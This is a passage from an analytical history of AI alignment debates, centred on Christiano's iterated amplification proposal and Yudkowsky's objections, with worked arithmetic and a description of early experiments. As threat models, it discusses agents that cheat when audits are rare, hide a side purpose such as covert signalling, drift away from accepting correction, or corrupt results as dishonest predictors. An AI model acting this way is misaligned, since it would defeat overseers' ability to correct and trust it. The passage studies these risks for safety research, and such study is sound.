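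Yudkowsky's larger objection was that Christiano seemed to be assuming the hardest part, that an approval-based AI could kill people only by making a prediction error. Nobody had shown this. Yudkowsky argued that a design for an AI that did "useful pivotal things" and never killed anyone except through a factual error would be "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI", his term for the problem of building an AI that is safe and beneficial.

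Christiano answered that he was assuming much less. He claimed only that an AI that worked well with human involvement could be turned into one that worked well with very little human involvement, provided it predicted people well enough. He called this "one step of ten" in his approach. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, as long as "well enough" meant that the predictions were really accurate and not just reasonable given the evidence. They still disagreed about the other steps. Christiano held that errors about what people want don't make an AI pursue alien goals. Yudkowsky held that a useful AI that could kill only through a factual error would already be the full solution, which Christiano had not yet presented.

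## 2014 to 2018: Building a stronger overseer from many approved assistants

Predicting an overseer's approval saves her time, but it doesn't make her better at judging plans. If the town's engineer can't tell a good pump schedule from a disastrous one, perfectly predicting her opinion won't distinguish them either. In 2014 Christiano proposed having the agents she oversees help her judge, a process he called bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one that thinks quickly. The smarter one can then take a long time to judge the work of an agent that is smarter still. He expected this to continue until technology, rather than the overseer, limited how smart the agents were.

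In Christiano's example, an overseer named Hugh rates the actions of an agent named Arthur. Before rating an action, Hugh may consult a second copy of Arthur. He oversees that copy too, and may consult a third copy about it. The definition allows this chain to continue forever, but nobody has to carry it out in full. As Arthur learns from Hugh's ratings, he becomes better at helping Hugh rate later actions.

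Christiano later described a version that he said programmers could already write, though it wouldn't work very well. Occasionally, other agents of the same kind help a person look for faults in one of the agent's actions, and she then scores it. The other actions go unscored. He had also wanted a slightly less intelligent program to filter what the agents told her. He dropped the filter when he saw that the agents might find ways to communicate with it, and said this could be a bad omen.

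### Amplify, distill, repeat

In 2016 Christiano developed the idea into a proposal named ALBA. A person trains a fast but limited agent, many runs of that agent make up a slower and more capable system, and that system trains the next fast agent. By 2018 the general procedure had the name iterated distillation and amplification. In this outline, H is the person and A is the current assistant:

```
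A = Imitate(H)               # A0, the first assistant
repeat:
    Group = Amplify(H, A)    # H shares out the task among copies of A
    A = Distill(Group)       # the next assistant learns from the group
```

Suppose H is a personal assistant and A0 has learned to do the job about as well as H. H can have one copy of A0 schedule a client's meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the budget, and then combine the results. This group costs more to run than one copy of A0, but it makes better decisions. The next assistant, A1, learns to produce the group's results more quickly, and H then works with copies of A1.

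Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives a smaller example. An assistant has the facts needed to tell whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but can't put them together. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a liter of water. From its answers, 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

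AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, was trained in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search used the network many times to look further ahead, and the network then learned to predict the move the search would choose. But the program could also learn from who won each game. A personal assistant's work has no such final score, so the group's judgment is the standard.

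Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* outlines the procedure but doesn't specify the algorithms for amplifying, learning rewards and keeping the agent reliable. Most of the difficulty is in those algorithms.

### Why each round ends in distillation

A group could keep splitting questions without ever training a new assistant. If it splits a question into ten parts, then each part into ten more, and continues for six levels, it needs a million answers at the bottom and 1,111,111 in total, including those it assembles at the higher levels. *Capability amplification* describes such computations as easy to specify but "exponentially expensive".

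Distillation avoids most of this work. Suppose training each new assistant takes 10,000 worked examples. In each example, ten copies of the current assistant each answer one part of a question and H combines their answers, for 11 answers in all. Six rounds of training then take 660,000 answers, fewer than a single question requires without distillation. After that, the sixth assistant answers each new question in one step, if it has learned to reproduce its group's answers.

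H still has to take part 60,000 times. At half an hour each, that is 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Developers could spread this over many people or train a model to do H's part. OpenAI avoided the problem in its first experiments with the method, which used simple algorithmic tasks, by replacing the person with an algorithm.

### The inductive claim

The case for safety works like a proof by induction. The first assistant is safe because it does what H would do. If An is safe, and the group of H and copies of An is also safe, then An+1 is safe because it learned from that group. The same reasoning applies to every later assistant, however capable it becomes.

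In Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the aim is an assistant that is safe in the narrow sense that it only tries to help its operators and never tries to kill or manipulate them. It may still make mistakes, and it can't prevent a nuclear war unless people could have done so with enough help. Zhu compares its value to that of a team of 1,000 competent people working for ten years.

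An induction works only if its step holds every time. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Small distortions could also add up. If each person delegates oversight to the next, the hundredth may badly misunderstand what the first wanted.

Christiano's answer was to make each assistant corrigible rather than give it a copy of H's wishes. By corrigible he meant roughly that the assistant tries to help, worries that it may be failing to, and checks with its overseer when it is unsure. He thought that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more corrigible, and would therefore correct some of the errors it inherited. Suppose each round adds one unit of distortion. Without correction, there are 100 units after 100 rounds. If each assistant also removes half of the distortion it inherits,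 the total never reaches two.

Nobody had shown that corrigibility works this way. According to Zhu, Christiano agreed that it might be impossible to teach safely, or might not correct itself, and said he would then be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda. Yudkowsky's objection in 2018 was more basic, because he doubted that a group of safe assistants would itself be safe.

### What the step requires

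The first requirement is that amplification add capability without adding harmful optimization, which can arise even when every assistant does its own job well. Zhu imagines an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants suggests increasing views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, counts each view three times. An unusual input, such as a strangely persuasive argument, might also make a group of normally sensible assistants behave unpredictably.

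The second requirement, informed oversight, is that the overseer can see why the agent acted as it did. Christiano's example is an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and gives an argument that no physicist can follow. An unaided overseer is in the same position as the town's engineer, but a group can divide up the argument and examine each part. Christiano compared this kind of group oversight to a team of 20 people overseeing one person who is only slightly smarter than they are.

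The agent also has to help the overseer. In Zhu's account, its training rewards it for answering questions about its reasons in as much detail as the overseer wants. A full examination takes a lot of resources, so the group examines actions only at random and penalizes any sign of subversion very heavily. If cheating gains an agent 10 points when nobody looks, and the group examines 1% of its actions, the penalty has to exceed 990 points for cheating to lose points on average.

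This calculation assumes that an audit would detect the cheating and that the agent is trying to maximize its score. Neither assumption is certain. Zhu acknowledged that nothing guarantees an agent's explanations match its actual reasoning, and described getting AI systems to give comprehensible explanations as a major open problem. An agent with some other goal might accept a 1% risk if one success would let it escape any penalty.

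The third requirement is reliability in rare cases. An assistant that behaves well on every training example may still do something terrible in a situation its training never included. The group can look for such situations by inventing test cases to make the assistant misbehave, or by examining its internal workings. In 2018, Christiano thought this was very hard but saw no fundamental reason it should be impossible.

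A group of assistants can reduce ordinary errors by voting. If each assistant answers correctly 80% of the time, the majority among 11 independent answers is right about 98.8% of the time. But copies of one model are not independent, because they learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. If all 11 misunderstand a question in the same way, they will unanimously choose the wrong answer.

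### Matching the group or satisfying it

The new assistant can learn from the group in two ways. In the imitation-based version, it learns to give the answer the group would give. In the approval-based version, it produces its own answer, the group rates that answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

The argument for safety is simpler with imitation, because if an organization would do nothing terrible, neither would a perfect imitation of it. Suppose each group consists of one person and two assistants, and A0 does nothing. A1 then imitates one person, A2 imitates an organization of three, and An imitates an organization of 2ⁿ − 1. That is 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than the population of the Earth after 33.

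An assistant trained to imitate a group won't do so perfectly. Suppose the group multiplies two eight-digit numbers by dividing up the steps, but the assistant has to answer at once. If it can't do the multiplication, its closest imitation is to confidently state a 16-digit number that is probably wrong. An assistant trained on the group's approval could instead learn to give an estimate and say that it is one, because the group would rate that more highly.

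But approval brings back Yudkowsky's worry about agents that find and exploit their overseer's mistakes. Christiano argues that the overseer is now a group more capable than the agent, and so harder to fool. Zhu says the plan combines both methods. Imitation gets each new assistant started, while most of the assurance of safety comes from the ratings and the questions about the assistant's reasoning.

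### The demand for low overhead

Christiano wanted safe systems to cost little more than unsafe ones. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he set the long-term goal of finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned version that "works nearly as well". His earlier test for this was that developers who can build an AI that designs rockets because rockets help it make paperclips should also be able to build one that designs rockets for people, without side effects those people would dislike and at little extra cost.

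He set this standard because he thought competition caused most of the problem. A developer whose safe AI ran ten times slower would lose business and influence to less careful rivals, and in 2018 he called even a slowdown of that size almost hopeless. Without competition, people could take as long as they needed to build AI safely, although he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain because people want nicer things soon.

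Iterated distillation and amplification might meet the standard when the finished assistant is in use, because that assistant is a single trained model like any other. It was less clear whether training the assistant would meet the standard, because the group has to do a great deal of work in every round, and developers who reward their AI only for results can skip that work.

Resolving the dilemma doesn't necessarily require low overhead. A careful project that was years ahead of everyone else and had to perform only one pivotal act could be ten times slower and still succeed. Christiano doubted that any project would have such a lead, since he expected the first very powerful AI to appear in a world full of systems almost as good. Zhu describes how the plan might succeed in such a world. Two countries in an arms race each build assistants that remain under human control, and the assistants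 help them negotiate a treaty. Researchers then have time to solve the harder problems properly.

### How far G would rise

If the inductive claim holds, the third premise of the dilemma is no longer fixed. G is low when the overseer is an unaided person, but each new group can vouch for a more capable agent than the last. Zhu describes a round as two steps forward and one step back. Amplification produces a group much stronger than the current assistant, and distillation produces a new assistant whose strength is between the two, so the overseer stays ahead of the agent it is training.

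Suppose A0 has a capability of 10, T is 20, and each distillation loses one point. The table compares a case in which amplification adds four points every round with one in which it adds four, then three, then two, then one.

| Round | Steady gains: group | Steady gains: new assistant | Shrinking gains: group | Shrinking gains: new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
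| 3 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 17 | 16 |

If the gains stay steady, the fourth assistant can do the work, and a more capable group has approved it, so G has risen above T. If the gains shrink, the process stalls once amplification adds no more than distillation loses, and the dilemma remains because G never exceeds 17.

*Capability amplification* describes such a stall in terms of an obstruction, which divides all possible agents into a lower and a higher set such that no amplified agent from the lower set can match any agent in the higher one. Suppose, for example, that someone's brain holds a random yes-or-no answer for every possible string of bits, and she can take in one bit a second. A group that works for a day can learn her answers only for strings of up to 86,400 bits. More assistants don't help, because the only way to find the other answers is to ask her.

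A more realistic example is a group writing a textbook on general relativity. The workers have never encountered calculus, and each works for only one day. If nobody can learn the subject in a day, the group has to write the book without any worker understanding it, which the essay calls a hard problem. Zhu thought the workers might manage it with a large shared memory, much as ants run a colony that no ant understands, but he was unsure of the details. Even if they succeeded, they might find it hard to tell whether what they had built was safe, because the understanding would be spread across the notes and no worker would have it.

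Under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification approaches a limit that the essay calls Ω. It resembles what Christiano elsewhere named HCH, a person who can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. No number of rounds of amplification can achieve what Ω can't. Christiano was hopeful that Ω could do nearly anything, because he thought that most people above some level of intelligence can eventually work out whatever a smarter person could.

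Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. If someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and each 20-point drop in IQ makes the same progress take 100 times as long, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³, or two billion, years. The numbers matter less than the assumption that more time can make up for lower intelligence, which fails if the proof needs an idea the slower thinker could never reach. Even if the assumption holds, distillation still has to compress two billion years of thought into something a computer can run.

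G can also stop rising while capability continues to grow. Suppose that in the second round of the case with steady gains, the group overlooks a hidden goal in the assistant it is training. That assistant then helps oversee the third, which helps oversee the fourth. The fourth still reaches 22, which is enough for the work, so everyone involved may think the plan has succeeded, even though the group's approval is no longer a good reason to trust the assistant.

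## 2018: Whether safety carries over from the parts to the whole

Christiano's plan to build stronger overseers through repeated amplification and distillation works only if a group of safe assistants is itself safe. Yudkowsky explained his doubts about this in a summary he wrote on 16 March 2018. MIRI (2018) published it on its blog on 19 May, almost unedited, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. The argument continues in the comments on LessWrong's copy, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018).

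Yudkowsky's general complaint was that too many details of the plan were unsettled. When he raised an objection, Christiano's answer dealt with it but seemed to make another difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky couldn't see a single version of the plan that avoided all the difficulties. He warned that he might be criticizing his own misunderstanding. He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because he thought it rare for anyone to have an idea that squarely addressed any part of the problem.

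### Clerks who can't see what they compute

Yudkowsky began by arguing that aligned parts don't always make an aligned whole, which he expected Christiano to accept. His example was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room produces sensible replies in Chinese. Searle used it to argue that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the man inside still can't order the food he likes, because he doesn't know which characters are about food.

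Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a large group of people who would each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Suppose the town with the flooding problem divides its pump model among 500 clerks, each of whom adds or multiplies a few numbers and passes on the result. Together they select a schedule that floods the town. Every clerk would have refused to cause a flood, but none saw anything that looked like one. Letting them refuse steps they disliked wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which steps to refuse.

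Christiano replied that his argument didn't rely on good parts adding up to a good whole. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens," he wrote. It comes from specific optimization pressures in the system that select for results nobody wanted. He hoped to start with weak agents that have no such pressures, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and repeat. On this view, the safety of the clerks' work depends on where the calculation they are carrying out came from. If it came from a program that was searching for a way to flood the town, the mistake was running that program.

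One commenter on LessWrong answered that there is always pressure toward misalignment, even between ordinary employers and employees. Christiano said that removing this pressure was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have done it. He worried that it could come from people deliberately optimizing for results to keep up with competitors, from ideas that spread through the group just because they are good at spreading, or from an imitated person who occasionally starts scheming.

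Eric Langlois raised a similar problem in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's 2018 contest for objections to his approach. Christiano wanted to protect each assistant from manipulation by showing it only a little information at a time. Langlois pointed out that assistants passing small messages can still carry out any computation together, including a harmful one that someone has hidden in the question. Hackers attack ordinary software in a similar way, by stringing together harmless fragments of a program's own code. Langlois credited William Saunders with pointing out that the limit could also make an attack harder to notice, because no assistant sees enough of it. Christiano awarded Langlois $3,000.

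### One-day workers and a hard piece of mathematics

Christiano had asked for an example of something his system couldn't do, and Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, and the Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. For a network with a million weights, the table would need a trillion entries, so Hessian-free optimization uses this information without writing out the table.

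The workers in Yudkowsky's example are clever but start out knowing only arithmetic, and each works for one day, long enough to learn algebra. He wanted a task that nobody could do by metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. He thought the workers could succeed only by blindly operating a more intelligent program, like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". (A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that can run any program.) Their good intentions would then influence the program no more than the dog's would.

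Christiano said the obvious way to settle this was to run the experiment. That wasn't possible, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought they could find simpler tasks on which they expected different results. In the comments he predicted good demonstrations within a year or two. Asked about them two years later, he said progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

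Christiano used AlphaGo as a model of amplification, but Yudkowsky also doubted that it supported the plan, because a game of Go has a winner to learn from. Suppose instead that a network plays a little better the longer it runs, up to some limit, and is never trained on who won. Someone could train a second network to start where the first ends up after 100 steps, and then run it for another 200. The result would be faster, but it would still be limited by the evaluations the first network eventually settles on.

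Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he still expected that to be enough. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But the plan gave each worker only a day, because training needs too many examples for each to take a month. As he understood it, the first agents would also be less intelligent than the average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

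The length of each worker's life mattered in the comments too. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. A commenter who had doubted that such work could be split up thought they probably could, since they would have about 1,900 years in total. But he didn't think ten million scientists with ten minutes each could do what one scientist does in a week, even though they would have 190 years in total. A scientist with a week might spend a day or two learning what the others had found and still have time to add something. A scientist with ten minutes would have no time to learn it, so the knowledge would have to be spread over people acting as "human transistors".

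Christiano replied that people can divide knowledge as well as work. For example, a theory might say that reality is whatever satisfies two constraints, with one person responsible for each. If the group came up with a theory that nobody could take apart, it might contain a hidden optimizer. But an optimizer trying to subvert the system has to think about how to do it, and other workers could look for those thoughts. This answer works only if the workers can divide the job of understanding those thoughts into small pieces, and the commenter's objection would apply to that job too.

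Ordinary companies provide some support for Christiano's view. Another commenter noted that companies produce things no employee could produce alone, yet behave only moderately badly, perhaps because their executives roughly understand the whole. But executives have years to develop that understanding, while the workers in Yudkowsky's example have a day.

Yudkowsky saw one other way for the group to succeed, which was to search for whatever the workers would approve of most strongly. He expected a search much smarter than the workers to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one", and said that amplification works only if it can add capability without such a search.

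### Checking for a hidden purpose

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes and count its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals, and testing it on more cubes would not reveal this. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily train an AI to produce something that does X, but they want something optimized for X and nothing else.

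This gives careless developers an advantage, because they only have to reward the AI for solved cubes. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that all such extra difficulties would together add two years to developing a safe AI.

To deal with the problem, Christiano relied on informed oversight and on the search for rare failures. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. The overseer, which might share part of the agent's neural network, wouldn't need to think of cellphone signals in advance. It could ask what each part of the program was for, and would become suspicious if some part had nothing to do with cubes. But an AI that wanted to hide something could give every part a plausible use.

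### What exact imitation would require

Exact imitation would avoid the whole problem, because a perfect copy of a person has exactly that person's purposes. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in Christiano's work. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable giving Christiano the keys to the universe, because he expected to get them back.

But he thought perfect imitation was harder than superhuman performance. It is easier to build a Go program that can beat the 19th-century Japanese master Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, but they can't imitate them without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that imitates people exactly must be able to represent entire human minds, and is probably smarter than anyone alive. Developers would need this dangerous AI before they could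 begin the procedure meant to produce a safe one.

They could settle for a less exact copy, in which case safety depends on how the copy differs from the person. Yudkowsky would still mostly trust a copy of Christiano identical except for being five IQ points duller. But if the copy is only good enough that nobody can tell it from a human, it might have any purpose that humans can't detect. He thought even a decent copy of someone with an IQ of 90 thinking for a day would require an AI clever enough to hide things from its makers.

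Christiano agreed that nobody could count on perfect imitation. He wanted imperfect imitations that might "mess up all over the place" but wouldn't pursue harmful ends, so that a poor imitation would be less competent but no less safe. This requires the overseer to recognize harmful reasoning, which raises the problem of the cellphone signals again. The researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was most worried about inexact imitation and about tasks that groups can't divide up.

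Since then, language models have imitated people's writing well enough to be very useful without being smarter than everyone alive. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim about how much intelligence a useful imitation needs. But the imitation is inexact, so its usefulness doesn't establish what else such a model might be doing.

### The price of catching a bad predictor

Yudkowsky recalled Christiano's earlier proposal for getting faithful imitations of people from AIs that nobody could trust. Developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one had accurate prediction as its only goal. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would find out what a real person did and drop the ones that had been wrong. As Yudkowsky understood it, the system would take a million times as much computation to run.

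He also estimated how many real people it would take. Suppose a group exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor can corrupt the result by replacing a billion of them. The predictor has to assign about a millionth of its total probability to the false messages, which leaves a millionth less for the true ones. Each comparison with a real person multiplies the dishonest predictor's odds, relative to an honest one, by 0.999999, so n comparisons multiply them by 0.999999ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n/1,000,000). The table assumes even starting odds and that each comparison takes one person a day.

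| Comparisons | Odds of the dishonest predictor | Years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37 to 1 | 2,700 |
| 7 million | 1 to 1,100 | 19,000 |
| 14 million | 1 to 1.2 million | 38,000 |

Yudkowsky argued that seven million comparisons wouldn't be enough, because with a million predictors, some of the dishonest ones could gamble on unlikely answers and get far ahead by luck. He therefore doubled the figure to 14 million. He thought it might take that many for each bad predictor, but he wasn't sure.

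Christiano's best guess was that each bad predictor would take only a constant number of comparisons to eliminate. He didn't show how, but it is possible if developers can find revealing questions. If an honest predictor gives the true answer twice as much probability as a dishonest one does, each answer halves the dishonest one's odds, and ten answers divide them by 1,024. Getting rid of a million bad predictors would then take about ten million days of work, compared with 14 trillion on Yudkowsky's more pessimistic figure. Yudkowsky's calculation assumes there are no revealing questions, because the dishonest predictor spreads its false answers so thinly.

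By then Christiano no longer had much hope for the proposal, partly because he thought a million predictors wouldn't be enough. He also agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. He had become more optimistic about proving that a system behaves well and about examining its inner workings.

### What would have made Yudkowsky take the plan seriously

Yudkowsky ended his objections with a list of what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification. In simpler words, it says:

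1. Before unaligned AI ends the world, developers can build AIs that learn to imitate people, and AIs that learn to imitate groups of those imitations.
2. Both kinds of imitation keep the goodness of the original people, even though they are imperfect.
3. Groups of them are capable enough for a pivotal act, and the members' goodness governs what the group does.
4. Developers either can trust one AI to do the imitating, or have a way to get faithful imitations out of many AIs they can't trust.

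He thought the first option in the last condition defeated the purpose, because anyone who could trust such a powerful AI to imitate people could use the same method to align an AI directly. He wanted the other option to work with about 100 trustworthy people and a slowdown closer to 20-fold than to a million-fold. A scheme that needed millions of people would also have impressed him, if someone could describe a way of organizing them that he trusted.

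Without all this, he expected one of three outcomes. The plan would never start if its builders waited until they had enough computing power and enough people. If they used weak AIs to imitate people, it would fail, and if they used a superintelligence, it would "just plain kill you". The last two outcomes are the safe-but-insufficient dilemma again, applied to the imitators instead of the finished assistant.

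Christiano considered most of the difficulties legitimate but couldn't tell why Yudkowsky thought them so hard. He said that any method using large-scale machine learning would face the same ones, and that MIRI's theoretical research looked to him like procrastination. This is a fair defense of working on the plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan raises G, because every available method might fail.

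### Irregularities in what a network learns

Later in 2018 Yudkowsky restated the disagreement in a comment on Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. He thought Christiano reasoned as though "We train for X and get X". In his view, developers who train for X get something that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles", irregularities like those behind adversarial examples (images that look normal to people but that a network gets badly wrong). He didn't think any feasible amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles.

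A powerful AI makes the irregularities more dangerous because it searches more widely and so finds more of them, just as it finds more fatal plans that would win approval. It may also prefer the plans it misjudges as harmless, because they avoid the trade-offs that safety requires. Yudkowsky made the point more generally when he wrote that any output that accomplishes a goal is already strange compared with a random one, and may be strange in other ways too.

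Christiano answered that developers would train the system on the strange inputs it produced. If those inputs changed, its performance would drop for a while and then recover. Retraining wouldn't help with an irreversible mistake, but he thought avoiding such mistakes was easier than matching human judgment exactly. The assistant can err on the side of refusing plans that might have irreversible effects. It might refuse a hundred harmless plans for each dangerous one and still be useful.

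Another commenter doubted that this was possible for the largest tasks. Someone who asks an AI to help prevent nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a small, separate part of the job, since all of the AI's reasoning is about catastrophe. The wide margin works best for tasks such as designing a better battery, where most possible mistakes only waste money, and is less reassuring for a pivotal act.

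Yudkowsky also objected to checking an assistant's thoughts one by one. He argued that if people knew which properties of each step add up to intelligence and safety, they could build a safe AI directly. He added that nobody gets an airplane by learning to build birds and combining them into larger and larger platforms. Christiano agreed that any safe way to amplify could probably also produce a safe, though very expensive, AI without amplification, and he called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. But he pointed out that people might recognize which steps are safe without knowing which are effective, just as an inspector can reject an unsafe bridge without being able to design a good one.

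### An overseer slightly ahead of its trainee

Many of Yudkowsky's examples involve a dull overseer and a brilliant AI. Christiano didn't think developers would ever have to face that situation. In a 2017 Facebook exchange, he said that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build an aligned one with an IQ of 199. Training improves an AI gradually, so developers always have an overseer nearly as capable as the AI they are training. With amplification, the overseer can be more capable than the AI.

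Christiano used this to answer Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, which selected people for having many descendants and produced people who care about hundreds of other things. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he wrote that nothing in evolution was aimed at preventing this, whereas a developer can test the AI in situations where the right goal and a wrong one lead to different behavior, and can have another AI of nearly the same intelligence invent the tests. He also thought that training an AI to accept correction was more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about a precise goal.

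In the Facebook exchange, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would say an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but nobody is likely to have one. On this view, even if the first assistant is not very intelligent, the learning process that produces it has to be powerful and may already contain optimizers with their own goals. Building a series of slightly smarter assistants also takes time, so someone else will build the AI with an IQ of 200 directly.

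Christiano replied that the first assistant would be much like the AI systems of 2017, and that anyone who thought it already too dangerous or too weak should be able to say what such systems couldn't do. Shlegeris, again speaking for Yudkowsky, thought these systems couldn't help much with amplification until developers gave them better memory, attention and planning, and that the hidden optimizers would appear with those additions.

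The objection about competition is stronger than the one about the first assistant. A small difference in ability helps an overseer only if the overseer is safe to begin with, but AI systems in 2017 were too limited to do much harm, so there was time to test the early steps. Small steps are not necessarily quick, however. If each step took three months and 20 were needed, a rival who skipped the checks could be years ahead by the end.

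### Errors over fifty rounds

The safety of a long series of rounds depends on whether errors accumulate or get corrected. If each round independently has a 99% chance of keeping the assistant safe, and safety is never restored once lost, the chance that the assistant is still safe after 50 rounds is 60.5%. At 99.9% per round, it is 95.1%. To have a 99% chance after 50 rounds, developers would need about 99.98% per round.

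The assumption that rounds fail independently matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the training method has a basic flaw, in which case the first round fails, and otherwise no round ever fails. Then the chance of completing fifty rounds without a failure is 99%, the same as for the first round alone. Yudkowsky's objections are mostly about flaws of this kind. If the first learner is already an untrustworthy superintelligence, the number of later rounds makes no difference.

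Christiano expected assistants to correct some of what they inherited. Let eₙ be the error after round n, on a scale where 0 means that an assistant wants to be corrected exactly as much as its overseer would like. If each round removes half of the inherited error and adds 0.01, then

eₙ₊₁ = 0.5eₙ + 0.01.

The error settles at 0.02, where each round removes as much as it adds. If an assistant began with an error of 0.5, its successor after ten rounds would have an error of about 0.0205. The result depends heavily on the fraction of the error that each round corrects. In the next table, the error starts at zero and each round adds 0.01.

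| What happens to inherited error | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half of it is removed | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5% of it is removed | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| It stays the same | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| It grows by 10% | 0.16 | 11.6 |

Yudkowsky doubted that assistants would keep removing errors as they became smarter, because he thought deference was an unnatural way for a mind to work. He compared it to believing that 51 is prime. Developers might train an AI to say so, but 51 is 3 times 17, and an AI that gets better at arithmetic keeps finding reasons to abandon the belief. Similarly, he expected an AI with its own way of thinking to keep finding reasons not to defer to people. In the table, that would mean moving from the first row toward the last. Christiano expected intelligence to have the opposite effect, since a smarter assistant is better at predicting what its overseer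 would object to.

Even reliable correction can't prevent a sudden large error. Suppose an assistant with an error above 0.1 no longer wants anyone to correct it. The series is at 0.02, and ordinary errors of 0.01 will never push it past 0.1. But if one round in a hundred adds an error of 0.1, a single such round will. The chance that none of 50 rounds does this is 0.605, the same as without any correction. In the discussion of *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Christiano acknowledged that correction deals with gradual decline, and that developers would still need other methods to prevent an assistant from suddenly turning on them.

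Assistants also can't correct errors that neither they nor their overseers notice. If a tenth of each round's new error goes unnoticed, the noticed error settles at 0.018 while the unnoticed error grows by 0.001 a round. The total is 0.068 after 50 rounds and passes 0.1 in round 83. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that this kind of correction essentially describes, in the abstract, engineers testing a design, understanding what went wrong and fixing it. An AI that accepts correction doesn't interfere with the engineers, but they still have to find the problem.

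Christiano's plan therefore works only if groups divide up hard work without hiding its purpose, overseers notice most small errors, and tests catch nearly all of the large ones. Yudkowsky's objection holds if the group fails to recognize a harmful optimizer in even one round, when the AI is capable enough to prevent anyone from correcting it later.

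## 2018 to 2026: Experiments with teams and chains of weaker systems

Yudkowsky doubted that a group of workers who each had only one day could invent Hessian-free optimization, and Christiano wanted to settle the matter by experimenting with easier tasks. Researchers have since tried parts of his plan on puzzles, film reviews, novels and computer code. Most of these experiments test whether a group of limited workers can do what no member could do alone. Christiano's plan also requires the group to recognize harm, which fewer experiments address.

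### Puzzles with a hand-written overseer

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained neural networks on five kinds of puzzle without an answer key. One puzzle amounts to following a card through repeated, identical shuffles of a 64-card deck. To find where a card will be after 13 shuffles, the overseer asks the network where it will be after six, then where a card in that position will be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. At first the network answers at random. But the overseer can work out two or three shuffles from lookups alone, so the network learns those answers first. Using those answers, the overseer can work out up to seven shuffles, then up to 15, and eventually up to 63.

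A short program acted as the overseer and decided how to split each question. A second network learned to imitate this program, so the researchers needed only 6,000 to 24,000 of its decisions for each kind of puzzle, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification took slightly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, much less than the tenfold slowdown that Christiano had called almost hopeless.

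On these puzzles, amplification and distillation behaved roughly as he expected. The network was always a little less accurate than the group it was imitating, but over several rounds in a row the group kept improving and the network improved with it.

However, the program always split the questions correctly, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results did not show whether people can split real tasks. They were hopeful because a group doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of an assistant do 10% better than one, the next assistant can still improve by learning from them. At that rate, capability would more than double in eight rounds, provided distillation lost nothing. One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Some assistants would estimate costs, others would look for neighborhoods that each design served badly, and a person would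 decide how much each consideration mattered.

They also noted that the finished network may solve a puzzle in a completely different way from the group. An overseer might approve every step of the group's work, but the network learns only the group's answers, so nobody has approved the steps it takes to reach them. Anyone can check an answer about a shuffled deck, but people might have to wait years to check one about a transit system.

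### People who saw only fragments

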